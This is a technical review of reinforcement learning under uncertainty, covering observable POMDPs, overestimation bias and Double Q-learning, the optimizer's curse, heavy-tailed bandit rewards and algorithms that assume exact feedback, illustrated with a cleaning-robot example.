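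All of these results concern *planning*, where the designer already knows the probabilities. An agent that has to *learn* them faces a separate difficulty, which *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) illustrates with a combination lock. At each step one action is correct, and a single mistake moves the agent permanently to a losing state. The observations are the same whether or not it has made a mistake, until the last step, when it finds out whether it has won. An agent that knows the combination can plan perfectly, but one that doesn't has to try whole sequences. With two actions at each of 30 steps, there are about a billion sequences, and a faster computer would not reduce the number of attempts needed.

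### Planning with an informative sensor

In the lock, the observations contain no information about the state until the end. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, therefore ask what becomes possible if every observation is at least somewhat informative. Write Ob for the probabilities of the possible readings under belief b, and ‖·‖₁ for the sum of absolute differences. A POMDP is *observable* with constant ω > 0 if, at every step and for any two beliefs b and b′,

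‖Ob − Ob′‖₁ ≥ ω ‖b − b′‖₁.

The paper calls the constant γ, but this report uses ω because γ already stands for the discount factor. For the robot's 80% sensor, ω is 0.6. With two states, ω is Youden's index for the sensor.

The condition covers mixtures of states because comparing single states is not enough. Suppose there is a third room, a bathroom. The sensor always reads "kitchen" in the kitchen and "bathroom" in the bathroom, but in the hall it gives each reading half the time. Any two rooms differ in how often they produce each reading, yet being in the hall produces the same readings as having an even chance of being in the kitchen or the bathroom. Golowich and colleagues prove that planning stays hard if the condition covers only pairs of states.

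Under the full condition, their algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best in time

H (OA)^(C log(SH/ε)/ω⁴),

where H is the number of steps, S, A and O are the numbers of states, actions and observations, and C is a constant. Such a time is called *quasipolynomial*, because the exponent grows, but only with the logarithm of the problem's size. For a size n of 1,000, n^(log n) is about 10²¹, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹. The method is still far from cheap, but a polynomial-time algorithm is unlikely, because it would contradict the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common assumption about how hard logical puzzles are to solve.

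The algorithm works because, with an informative sensor, old observations soon stop mattering. Let one belief use the whole history, and start a second belief from complete ignorance t steps ago, updating it with the same actions and readings. The expected distance between them is then at most

(1 − ω⁴)ᵗ S.

For the robot, this falls below 0.01 after 39 steps. The planner can therefore treat the last t actions and readings as if they were the state and apply ordinary dynamic programming to these windows. The required t grows only with the logarithm of the desired accuracy, which is why the exponent contains a logarithm.

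The proof that the influence of old observations fades uses the KL divergence between the two beliefs, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. An action changes both beliefs through the same random process, which cannot increase the divergence. A particular reading can increase it, but on average a reading reduces it by the divergence between the two beliefs' predictions of that reading. Observability ensures that these predictions differ whenever the beliefs do, so the average reduction is at least (ω²/2)‖b − b′‖₁².

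This alone is too weak, because the distance ‖b − b′‖₁ can be much smaller than the square root of the divergence. The divergence might then shrink so slowly that the window would have to be longer than the task. Golowich and colleagues solve this by separating two cases. Either the distance is large enough for the divergence to fall proportionally, or the new divergence varies widely from one reading to another. This variation lowers the average square root of the divergence even if the plain average hardly moves. The average square root therefore falls by a steady percentage in both cases.

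The guarantee holds no matter how actions change the state, which suits engineers who can buy a better sensor but cannot change the building. It does require useful information at every step, so it doesn't cover the tiger problem, where the signal after opening a door is pure chance.

### Learning with an informative sensor

An agent that starts without the probabilities needs a similar condition. Liu and colleagues arrange the observation probabilities in a matrix with a column for each state, and call the POMDP *weakly revealing* if the matrix's S-th largest singular value is at least α > 0 at every step. Different mixtures of states then produce different distributions of readings, and α measures how distinguishable they are. For the robot's sensor, α is 0.6, the same as ω. The two constants can differ in general, but if either is positive, so is the other.

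Their algorithm keeps every weakly revealing model that explains the data almost as well as the best one. In each episode it picks the model that promises the highest reward, follows that model's best policy, and adds the result to the data. After k episodes its regret is at most

(a polynomial in S, A, O, H, 1/α and log k) × √k,

so the average loss per episode falls roughly as 1/√k. The proof has three steps:

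1. With high probability the true model always stays in the set. The chosen model therefore promises at least as much as the best policy really earns, and the regret in an episode is at most the gap between what the model promises and what its policy earns. That gap is small if the model predicts the sequences of actions and readings well.
2. The probability of a sequence can be written as a product of matrices that involve only observable quantities. Writing it this way means inverting the observation matrix, which magnifies errors by a factor of order 1/α.
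3. Every model in the set must fit the data from earlier policies. It can predict badly only when a new policy tests it in a direction that earlier data did not cover, and there are only so many independent directions.

Some dependence on 1/α is unavoidable. Liu and colleagues construct problems in which any learner needs on the order of 1/(αH) episodes, unless it tries exponentially many action sequences.

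They also extend the condition to readings from m consecutive steps. This covers the tiger problem with m = 2, because the agent can listen immediately after opening a door. The algorithm then has to try random actions to find out what the later readings reveal, and the number of episodes can grow as Aᵐ. A matching lower bound shows that growth of this kind is necessary. Because the random actions continue to reduce reward, the guarantee applies to the final policy and not to regret during learning.

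Liu and colleagues count only episodes, not computing time, and choosing the most promising model can take exponential time. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) removes that step. Its algorithm learns a near-optimal policy in quasipolynomially many episodes and computing steps. The algorithm again treats windows of recent history as states, but it has to learn how one window leads to the next. To do that, it must visit every reachable hidden state without seeing any of them. It looks for a small set of policies whose distributions of readings can be combined, with bounded weights, to give the distribution under any other policy. Because different mixtures of hidden states produce different distributions of readings, policies that cover all the distributions also cover all the reachable states. The algorithm can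 compute such a set only from its current, imperfect model, so it alternates between exploring with the set and improving the model.

In all three papers, the reward is a fixed function of the observation, so the results concern observed reward, as the Q-learning proofs do.

### Readings chosen by an adversary

Observability holds for random sensor errors because they leave a statistical trace of the true state. An adversary who chooses the errors can remove that trace. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang et al., 2020) studies this case. When the true state is s, the adversary can show the agent any state in a set B(s). The agent acts on the state it sees, but the reward and the next state still depend on s. The aim is to find the policy with the highest value against its worst-case adversary.

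A follow-up, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), reports their finding that an optimal stationary policy, one that uses the same rule from observations to actions at every step, need not exist. The two-room robot shows how this can happen if the adversary may display either room at any time. To earn the full 6 from the kitchen, the robot must always clean, regardless of the reading, because the adversary would display any reading that made it leave. But that policy earns only 3 from the hall. If the robot ignores the readings and crosses 8% of the time, it earns 3.57 from the hall but only 4.7 from the kitchen. No stationary policy is best from both rooms, so the designer has to decide how much each starting point matters. Singh and colleagues had found the same conflict when states merely look alike.

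In this example, memory resolves the conflict if the robot knows where it starts. It can ignore the sensor, cross once if it starts in the hall, and then clean forever, which earns 5.4 starting from the hall and 6 from the kitchen. This works because crossing never fails. If the door sometimes stuck, the robot would gradually lose track of where it is, and the sensor readings could not correct the error.

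The 2020 paper gave no explicit algorithm for finding an optimal policy under attack. The follow-up trains the agent and an adversary in turn, each against the current version of the other.

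## 1993 to 2021: overestimation from choosing the largest noisy estimate

Q-learning moves each table entry towards a *target*, r + γ max_b Q(s′,b), so every update uses the largest of several estimates. If the estimates contain random errors, the largest one probably has a positive error. Suppose two actions are both worth 5, and each estimate is independently 4 or 6 with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but the larger of the two is 6 three times out of four, so it averages 5.5, a bias of 0.5.

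### The size of the bias

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated this bias for a state with n equally good actions, whose estimates have independent errors spread uniformly between −e and e. The largest error is at most x only if all n errors are, so

P(largest error ≤ x) = ((x + e) / 2e)ⁿ.

This is the distribution of the largest of n uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, stretched to run from −e to e. The largest of the n numbers averages n/(n + 1), so the largest error averages

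2e × n/(n + 1) − e = e (n − 1)/(n + 1).

The target multiplies this by the discount factor, so the expected overestimate is γe(n − 1)/(n + 1). With ten actions, e = 1 and γ = 0.9, it is 0.9 × 9/11, or about 0.74. If one action is better than all the others by more than 2e, the bias is zero, because the errors cannot change which estimate is largest. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected a large bias in navigation, where many movements are about equally good, and a small one in games with few good moves.

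The overestimate also feeds back, because the entry that absorbs it later appears in other targets. If every state has ten equally good actions and every update adds fresh errors, the average bias B of the entries follows

B ← 0.9 × (B + 9/11).

Starting from zero, it goes to 0.74, 1.40 and 2.00, and eventually approaches 7.36.

This overestimate depends on how many similar actions a state offers, so it can change the agent's choices, whereas an equal overestimate everywhere would not. Suppose the cleaning robot must choose one room to stay in permanently. The kitchen has one cleaning programme, worth 6, and the hall has ten, each worth 3. The errors above leave the kitchen's entry at 6 on average but raise the hall's entries to 10.36, so the robot will usually choose the hall. The hall's 10.36 is also more than any policy can be worth, since rewards of at most 1 a minute limit the value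 to 10.

Thrun and Schwartz derived worst-case limits for tasks in which the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and nothing before that. The last action before the goal is worth 1, and overestimation gives the action before it a value of γ(1 + c), where c = e(n − 1)/(n + 1). If γ exceeds 1/(1 + c), the earlier action looks better than the final one, and the agent may never finish. With five actions and e = 0.1, this happens when γ is above 0.94. A lower γ causes a different problem on long paths, because values far from the goal are almost equal and a small bias can reverse their order. For a path of 60 steps with five actions, errors must stay below about 0.0094 even with the best choice of γ.

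In their experiments, a simulated robot had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Even the most successful of several methods for estimating values failed completely once the discount factor γ reached 0.98. A high discount factor also makes learning harder for other reasons, so overestimation was not necessarily the cause. More direct evidence came from one of the less successful methods, whose learned values were often too high by 10 or more, although no reward exceeded 1.

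### Why the convergence proofs still hold

The bias is proportional to the size of the errors. When values are stored in a table and the step sizes shrink suitably, the errors and the bias both go to zero, so convergence is still guaranteed.

A constant step size removes this guarantee. Suppose an action leads to a state with ten actions, each of which ends the episode with a normally distributed reward of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With a step size of 0.1, the entry for each of these ten actions keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of 0.23. The largest of ten independent normal errors averages 1.54 standard deviations, so the entry for the first action averages 0.9 × 1.54 × 0.23 = 0.32 instead of its true value of 0, however long the agent trains.

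The bias can also persist when the agent uses *function approximation*, calculating its estimates from a formula with adjustable parameters, such as a neural network, instead of storing each one separately. Correcting one estimate then shifts others, and some error may remain even if every reward is exact. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016) proved that such errors can cause overestimation even if they are not random or independent. If m actions have the same true value, and the errors in their estimates sum to zero with a mean square of C, the largest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). With ten actions and C = 1, this minimum is 1/3, which occurs when nine estimates are 1/3 too high and the tenth is 3 too low.

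### Double Q-learning

The bias arises because the same error influences both which action the agent picks and what value it assigns to that action. Van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, separated the two steps by giving the agent two tables, A and B:

1. The agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. It then tosses a coin to decide which table to update.
2. If the coin selects A, the agent finds the action a* with the highest entry for s′ in table A.
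3. It looks up the value of a* in table B and makes the update A(s,a) ← A(s,a) + α [r + γ B(s′,a*) − A(s,a)].
4. If the coin selects B, the two tables swap roles.

Each experience changes only one table, so a run of luck that makes a* look good in A does not also raise its value in B. The agent can use the average of the two tables to choose its next action.

This method can instead underestimate the maximum, because a* may not be the best action. Table B gives an unbiased estimate of a*'s value, but that value is below the maximum if another action is better. Suppose the robot compares one minute's cleaning in each room using the sensor with a standard deviation of 0.3, and each table holds one reading per room. The true reward is 0.3 for the hall and 0.6 for the other room. The larger reading in a table averages 0.66, which is above the true maximum of 0.6. The hall has the larger reading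 in table A 24% of the time, so table B's reading for the room that leads in table A averages 0.76 × 0.6 + 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.53, which is below the maximum. If both rooms were equally good, this method would have no bias.

Van Hasselt proved that both of Double Q-learning's tables converge to the correct values under much the same conditions as Q-learning. His roulette experiment shows how the two methods differ before they converge. The agent could place any of 170 one-dollar bets, almost all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or walk away, which paid nothing. The discount factor was 0.95. After 100,000 trials, each of which updated every action, Q-learning with a step size of 1/n valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. With a step size of 1/n^0.8, the range was $9.58 to $9.64. In both cases, an agent that chose the action with the highest estimated value would keep betting. Double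 Q-learning approached the correct values much faster, without significant underestimation.

Q-learning recovers slowly here partly because the next target includes 95% of any overestimate shared by all the bets. Even without new noise, more than half of an overestimate present after the first trial would remain after 100,000 trials with step sizes of 1/n, compared with about a tenth with step sizes of 1/n^0.8.

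In a second experiment, the agent had to cross a small grid, receiving a random reward of −12 or +10 for each step and 5 at the goal. Double Q-learning found much better policies than Q-learning, but after 10,000 steps its estimate of the starting position's value was hardly closer to the true value of 0.36. A policy can be good even when the estimated values are wrong, as long as they rank the actions correctly.

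### Larger tasks and adjustable bias

Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver then applied the idea to DQN, a form of Q-learning that had used a neural network to learn to play Atari video games, and called the result Double DQN. DQN calculates its targets with an older copy of the network, which it refreshes every 10,000 steps. In Double DQN, the current network picks the action and the older copy estimates that action's value. The two networks are not independent, so this only partly separates choosing an action from estimating its value.

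DQN overestimated values in all 49 games tested. The games are deterministic, so the overestimates came from errors in learning, not from noisy rewards. In two games, *Asterix* and *Wizard of Wor*, scores fell as the estimates rose sharply. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player 100%, the median score was 93.5% for DQN and 114.7% for Double DQN, even though Double DQN used settings tuned for DQN. When games began from positions in a human expert's play, the medians were 47.5% and 88.4%. Double DQN scored lower than DQN in some games, including *Centipede*, where the score fell from 63% to 21%.

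Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, made the bias adjustable. Their agent keeps N estimates of each action's value, takes the lowest for each action, and uses the highest of these minimums in its target. For the earlier case of ten equally good actions, their formula gives a bias of 0.74 with one estimate, 0.41 with two, 0.17 with three and almost exactly zero with four, and more estimates make it negative. The best N therefore depends on the number of similarly good actions, which can vary from state to state.

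Lan and colleagues also showed that overestimation can help. In their test, one action ended the episode with a reward of 0, and the other led to a choice of eight actions with noisy rewards. When those rewards averaged −0.1, Double Q-learning was the fastest to learn to avoid them. When they averaged +0.1, ordinary Q-learning learned fastest, and Double Q-learning settled on a worse policy. Overestimation attracts an agent to noisy options, which helps if those options are good. The agents stored their values in a table and used a constant step size of 0.01, so the bias mattered even without function approximation.

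Underestimation can also keep an agent from improving. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two states, a discount factor of 0.99 and estimation errors between −1 and 1. In the first state, the agent can stay for a reward of 1.1 a step, worth 110 in total, or move to the second state for a total of 100. If the agent currently values the first state at 100.16, staying appears to be worth 100.26. This lead of 0.26 over moving is small compared with the errors, so the agent picks the better action only 62% of the time. Its average estimate for the first state is then 100 + 0.62 × 0.26 = 100.16, the same as before. An estimate of 110, the correct value, would also stay the same, so the result depends on where learning starts.

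Ordinary Q-learning does no better in this example. The second state has two equally good actions, so the same errors inflate its value from 100 to 133. Q-learning then has a single fixed point, where staying is valued about 0.22 higher than the alternative, and the agent chooses correctly about 60% of the time.

According to Ren and colleagues, Double Q-learning had become a default in deep Q-learning by 2021. Methods that train a separate policy network alongside the value estimates often use a *clipped* version, which takes the lower of two estimates. Ren and colleagues show that this version can get stuck in the same way, and they propose using the larger of the usual estimate and one calculated from a simplified table of the agent's past experience. *Regularized Q-learning through Robust Averaging* (2024) instead lets the designer set the level of bias with a single parameter. REINFORCE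 does not have this problem because it takes no maximum over estimates.

### The optimizer's curse

The same bias affects people who compare investments or research projects. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer’s Curse*, showed that a decision maker who always picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof:

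estimate of chosen − true value of chosen
≥ estimate of chosen − true value of best
≥ estimate of best − true value of best.

The first inequality holds because no option has a higher true value than the best one, and the second holds because the chosen option has the highest estimate. The last line averages zero, so the first line must average zero or more. The proof does not require the errors to be independent.

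Smith and Winkler calculated that, for equally good options with independent normal errors, the average disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten. Real differences between the options reduce this disappointment, but less than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, their 2007 correction raised the figure from 0.22 to 0.54.

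Picking the option with the highest estimate may still be the right decision. In a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the error is in the payoff one expects from that option. But when one decision leads to another, the inflated payoff can distort the earlier choice, as it does for the robot choosing between rooms.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a *prior*, a probability distribution for the true values before any measurement. If the prior and the errors are normal, the revised estimate is

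prior mean + w × (estimate − prior mean), with w = prior variance / (prior variance + error variance).

Suppose cleaning programmes typically earn 0.4 a minute, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The robot has tried one programme once and recorded 0.9, with an error of standard deviation 0.3. It has tried another 100 times and recorded an average of 0.5, with an error of standard deviation 0.03. The weights on the recorded rewards are 0.10 and 0.92, so the revised estimates are 0.45 and 0.49, and the second programme is now the better choice. If all the errors had the same variance, the revision would change the expected reward but not the ranking.

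This removes the curse because each revised estimate is the average true value given the measurements. The choice depends only on those measurements, so picking the highest revised estimate introduces no bias. The correction accounts for random errors in the estimates, but not for a fixed error in what the reward measures.

It also works only if the prior and the error variances are right, and Ben-Haim asks where a decision maker would get them. *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, an essay on choosing charitable projects, argues that such Bayesian corrections are often unrealistic when people understand the uncertainty poorly. A company that runs many similar experiments has more information for estimating the prior and the error variances. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd and colleagues (2026) adjust the correction separately for each experiment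 to make it less sensitive to the prior. They report less bias than existing methods in simulations and in tests at Meta, even when some of their assumptions fail badly.

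## 2002 to 2021: what noise costs in samples, and the theorems that assume exact feedback

A decision maker can use Smith and Winkler's correction to decide how far to trust a noisy estimate, but not how many measurements to take. A learning agent measures an action by trying it, and each extra try loses reward if the action turns out to be bad. This loss is easiest to see in bandit problems, which have one state and several actions.

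Suppose two actions have mean rewards of 0.6 and 0.5. If the rewards are exact, the agent tries each action once, loses 0.1 in reward by trying the worse one, and chooses correctly from then on. If each reward contains normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, no number of trials can show with certainty which action is better.

Lai and Robbins worked out in 1985 how often a good learner must try the worse action. Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012), in *Bandits with heavy tail*, use a version in which the number of tries over n rounds is eventually at least

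log n / KL,

where KL is the KL divergence between the two actions' reward distributions. For normal noise with standard deviation σ and a gap of Δ between the means, KL is Δ²/(2σ²), here 0.02. Over 10,000 rounds the formula gives 9.21 / 0.02, or about 460 tries of the worse action and a regret of 46.

The logarithm comes from the risk of giving up on the better action too early. Suppose the second action is really slightly better than the first. The chance that it still looks 0.1 worse after m tries is roughly e^(−0.02m). An agent that gives up on it at that point would lose reward in every remaining round, so it needs to keep this chance near 1/n, which takes (log n)/0.02 tries.

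The bound applies only to learners that do well on every problem of the same kind. An agent that always picks the first action has no regret here, but it fails whenever the second action is better. The bound also holds only in the limit of very long runs, so for 10,000 rounds 460 is a guide, not a strict minimum.

For normally distributed noise, the formula for regret is 2σ² log n / Δ. Doubling the noise σ makes the regret four times as large. Increasing the number of rounds n from 10,000 to 100 million only doubles it. Halving the gap Δ also doubles the regret, because the agent needs four times as many tries and each adds half as much regret.

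### Upper confidence bounds

UCB1, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer published in 2002, achieves regret of this order with a simple rule. The agent gives each action a score, its average reward so far plus a bonus, and picks the action with the highest score. The bonus is the margin by which the average might plausibly be too low. For normal noise it can be

√(2σ² log(1/δ) / m),

where m is the number of tries and δ is the chance that the average is too low by more than this. An action can therefore win because it has paid well or because the agent has seldom tried it. With δ = 1/10,000, the worse action's bonus falls to 0.1 after 460 tries, the same number as before.

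UCB1 itself is more conservative. Its bonus at round t is √(2 log t / m), which at round 10,000 falls to 0.1 only after 1,842 tries. The proven guarantees are looser still. Bubeck and colleagues quote one for a general form of the method that allows a regret of 739 in this example, whereas an agent that tossed a coin every round would have a regret of 500. The guarantee is better than coin tossing only after about 15,500 rounds.

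### Rewards with heavy tails

These bonuses assume that extreme rewards are about as rare as under a normal distribution. *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhuang and Sui, 2021) lists financial prices, network delays and localization errors as cases where extreme values are much more common. Bubeck and colleagues assume only that the mean of |reward|^(1+ε) is at most u, for some ε between 0 and 1. The variance is finite when ε = 1 but can be infinite when ε is smaller, and none of the early Q-learning proofs allowed infinite variance.

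An action that gives a reward of 100 with probability 1/10,000, and otherwise nothing, has a mean reward of 0.01 and a variance of about 1. In 100 tries, there is a 1% chance that it gives the reward at least once, which would raise its average to 1 or more. If the noise were normal with the same variance, an average that high would be about ten standard deviations above the mean.

A bonus that covered such cases would have to be very wide. With a variance of 1, m = 1,000 tries and δ = 1/10,000, the bonus for normal noise is 0.14. The general bound for an ordinary average is √(3/(δm)), which is 5.5, and Bubeck and colleagues show that its order of magnitude cannot be improved. This bonus grows with 1/δ instead of log(1/δ). An agent has to make δ smaller as the run goes on, so the bonuses grow until they exceed any difference between the actions, and the agent ends up choosing almost at random.

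Bubeck and colleagues therefore replace the ordinary average. Their simplest substitute is the *truncated mean*, which counts the t-th reward from an action as zero if its size exceeds

(ut / log(1/δ))^(1/(1+ε)).

In the example, with u = 1 and δ = 1/10,000, the limit at the 100th try is 3.3, so a payment of 100 does not count. Payments of 100 start to count after about 92,100 tries, by which time the action has paid about nine times on average. Until then the estimate is too low by 0.01. The limit causes this small bias, which shrinks as the limit rises, but it also protects the estimate from rare large errors.

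The *median-of-means* estimator splits the rewards into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. For δ = 1/10,000 it uses 74 blocks. A single huge reward distorts only its own block's average. The proof uses an error margin large enough that each block's average is off by more than the margin with probability at most 1/4. The median can be off by more than the margin only if at least half the averages are, which has a probability below 1/10,000.

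Both methods bring back the logarithm of 1/δ. Truncation depends on where zero is, so adding the same constant to every reward can change the agent's choices. The median-of-means does not have this problem, but it takes more memory, and the bonus still requires a bound on the size of the noise. A third method, Catoni's estimator, has better constants but requires a finite variance and storage of every reward. *Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Heavy Tailed Rewards* (2020) proves a lower bound on the regret of this robust form of UCB, whichever of the three estimators it uses.

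If the variance is finite, the regret is of order (log n)/Δ, as it is for bounded rewards. For smaller ε it is of order (log n)/Δ^(1/ε), and Bubeck and colleagues prove that no learner can improve on this dependence. Their construction gives the following two problems, each with mean rewards of 0.2 and 0.1. The last column applies Lai and Robbins's formula to a million rounds.

| ε | Better action | Worse action | Tries of the worse action |
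| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | pays 5 with probability 0.04 | pays 5 with probability 0.02 | 2,200 |
| 0.5 | pays 25 with probability 0.008 | pays 25 with probability 0.004 | 11,200 |

With the least favourable gap for a given number of rounds n, regret grows as n^(1/(1+ε)), ignoring logarithmic factors. Over a million rounds, this gives 1,000 for ε = 1 and 10,000 for ε = 0.5, ignoring constants as well.

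### Known and deterministic rewards

Many theorems about decision processes assume that the agent already knows the rewards and so doesn't need to estimate them. Dynamic programming, which calculates the best policy by working backwards from later values to earlier ones, takes the mean rewards and transition probabilities as inputs. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Deterministic Systems with Value Function Generalization* (Wen and Van Roy, 2013) defines a model as known if enough computing power could determine these quantities to any accuracy without further data, so that the remaining difficulties are purely computational.

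Without this premise, the agent has to estimate the inputs. Reward errors of size e cause a loss of at most 2e/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, this bound guarantees a loss of at most 0.1 only if the errors are at most 0.005. The robot's dirt sensor, with its standard deviation of 0.3, would need 3,600 readings for every state and action just to bring the standard error down to 0.005.

Theorems about regret also often assume fixed rewards, so the agent has to learn only where its actions lead. With S states, A actions, episodes of H steps and T steps in total, the algorithm of Azar and colleagues has a regret of about √(HSAT) for long enough runs, which is the best possible apart from logarithmic factors. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* adds a bonus similar to UCB's to Q-learning and proves a regret of about √(H³SAT) with deterministic rewards.

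Both results extend to random rewards because the noise adds little regret. After trying an action t times, the agent knows the action's mean reward to within about 1/√t, so a bonus of that size covers the noise. The sum of 1/√t over N tries is at most 2√N. If the agent spreads T tries over SA combinations of state and action, these bonuses add up to at most 2√(SAT). The regret bound of Azar and colleagues is already larger than this by a factor of about √H, which is 10 for episodes of 100 steps.

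Random transitions require more samples than noisy rewards because the value of the next state can be anything from 0 to H, while a reward lies between 0 and 1. The simpler of the two Q-learning bonuses is proportional to H√(H/t), where the first H is this range of values. Reward noise would need a bonus of order √(H/t), which is H times smaller. The agent also has more to learn about transitions than about rewards. Zhuang and Sui give the confidence intervals of UCRL2, an earlier algorithm. With S states, its interval for the transition probabilities is about 2√S times as wide as its interval for the reward, or about 20 times as wide with 100 states.

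The calculation relies on the error falling as 1/√t, which it doesn't do when the variance is infinite. Zhuang and Sui replace UCRL2's average reward with a robust estimate and obtain a regret of about

DS√(AT) + (SAT)^(1/(1+ε)).

D is the average number of steps needed to travel between the two states that are farthest apart. The first term comes from the transitions and the second from the rewards. When ε is below 1, the second term grows faster with T. With 10 states, 4 actions, D = 10 and ε = 0.5, it overtakes the first after about 25 million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. A lower bound of order (SA)^(ε/(1+ε)) T^(1/(1+ε)) shows that no algorithm can avoid this growth in T. Assuming deterministic rewards is therefore harmless for bounded noise but not for noise with very heavy tails.

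Zhuang and Sui tested their methods on two small tasks with noise of infinite variance. Over 30 runs, robust versions of UCRL2 and Q-learning ended well ahead of ordinary Q-learning and posterior sampling, even though the researchers had tuned the confidence intervals of both. The non-robust methods earned more at first but settled on worse policies. All the robust methods require ε in advance, which the researchers think is probably unavoidable without further assumptions.

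They also added truncation to a deep Q-network that learned to drive a simulated car out of a valley. The limit on rewards rose as the network gained experience of similar states. This version soon found a nearly optimal policy, while networks that clipped every reward to between −5 and 5, or did not clip at all, got stuck. Fixed clipping is common in deep reinforcement learning, and it can turn harmless noise into systematic error. Suppose one action gives a reward of 25 with probability 0.008 and another always gives 0.1. The first has twice the mean reward, but clipping at 5 reduces its mean from 0.2 to 0.04, so the agent will learn to prefer the second.

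### An algorithm that needs exact rewards

Wen and Van Roy rely more fundamentally on exact feedback. They consider tasks in which the reward and the next state are fixed functions of state, action and step. Their agent starts with a class of candidate functions that contains the correct value function Q*. For example, the candidates might be all weighted sums of K known features, with separate weights for each step.

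The algorithm, *optimistic constraint propagation*, works as follows:

1. In each state, the agent finds the highest value that any remaining candidate gives to each action, and takes the action with the highest such value.
2. After the episode, it calculates an upper and a lower limit for the value of each action it took. The upper limit is the reward plus the highest value that any remaining candidate gives to the next state. The lower limit uses the lowest such value.
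3. It discards all candidates that violate these limits.

This works because the agent learns from the last step of an episode at which the values already learned do not settle the value of its action. After that step, all remaining candidates agree on the values of the agent's actions, so its optimistic choices are optimal. The upper and lower limits for the unsettled value then coincide, and the agent learns this value exactly. If an episode has no unsettled step, every choice in it was optimal.

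The number of suboptimal episodes is therefore at most the *eluder dimension* of the class. This is the length of the longest list of state-action-step combinations in which no combination's value can be deduced from the earlier ones. For K features and H steps it is at most KH, much as K independent equations determine K unknown weights. Total regret has a fixed upper bound however long the agent runs, whereas in a noisy bandit it keeps growing with log n.

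In Wen and Van Roy's main example, the agent must move right 49 times in a row to reach the only reward. An agent that starts with all values at zero and explores at random needs about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ episodes on average to reach it once. With 20 features, optimistic constraint propagation took about 900 episodes, close to its guaranteed maximum of 1,000.

Noise in the rewards invalidates the third step of the argument, because a single wrong reward can eliminate the correct candidate. Suppose the robot chooses a room, cleans it for a minute and stops. The hall always gives a reading of 0.3, while readings in the kitchen average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.3. When limits conflict, the algorithm gives priority to the lowest upper limit, so the kitchen's estimated value is its lowest reading so far. Each kitchen reading has a 16% chance of falling below 0.3. After about six tries on average,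 the robot switches to the hall and never returns, so it gets 0.3 less true reward per minute than it would in the kitchen.

The noise in this example has a mean of zero, so it would not stop ordinary Q-learning with shrinking step sizes from converging. Wen and Van Roy show that, when every combination has its own table entry, their algorithm is the same as Q-learning with a step size of 1 and infinite starting values. A step size of 1 is ideal for exact rewards, where one observation is enough, but it doesn't average out noise.

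They also tested the algorithm on balancing a pendulum, with random disturbances of up to 2.5 added to control forces of 50. It did worse than it had without disturbances, but far better than a standard method based on least squares. The disturbances affected only the pendulum's motion, so this test does not show how the algorithm performs with a noisy reward.

### What noisy rewards cost in a deterministic system

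A different algorithm can handle reward noise in deterministic systems with moderately more samples. Du, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Agnostic Q-learning with Function Approximation in Deterministic Systems*, allow the optimal value function Q* to differ from the nearest candidate function by up to a for any state and action. They also assume a gap of at least Δ in every state between the value of the best action and that of any suboptimal action. Their agent predicts values by least squares where its data allow and otherwise explores further.

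With exact rewards, it finds the best policy in about as many episodes as the eluder dimension d, provided that Δ is at least of order a√d. With random rewards, under the same condition, the number of episodes is

(a polynomial in d and H) × log(1/p) / Δ²,

where p is the chance of failure. The factor 1/Δ² is the same as in the two-action bandit. A polynomial cost is plausible because the actions have fixed outcomes. The agent can repeat a sequence of actions from the same starting state, arrive at the same place every time, and average as many rewards there as it needs.

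Errors in the candidate functions can be much more harmful. Du and colleagues prove that, for linear functions of K features, some deterministic systems need on the order of 2^q episodes when the error a exceeds about √(poly(q)/K), even with a gap of 1. Here q sets the problem's difficulty and poly(q) is a polynomial in q. A polynomial-time learner can therefore tolerate errors of only about 1/√K, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is 1% of the gap with 10,000 features.

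| Rewards | Relation of Q* to the candidates | Gap | Episodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| exact | Q* is one of them | none needed | at most d suboptimal ones |
| exact | within a of one | at least of order a√d | of order d |
| random | within a of one | at least of order a√d | polynomial in d, H and 1/Δ |
| exact | within a of a linear function, with a above about √(poly(q)/K) | 1 | of order 2^q in the worst case |

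All four rows assume deterministic transitions. The exponential number of samples in the last row comes from a fixed error that depends on the state and action, not from noise, so averaging cannot remove it. A biased sensor can create the same kind of error. If the values are exactly linear in the true reward and the sensor is off by up to e at each step, the observed values may differ from a linear function by as much as H times e.

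### Why random transitions are harder

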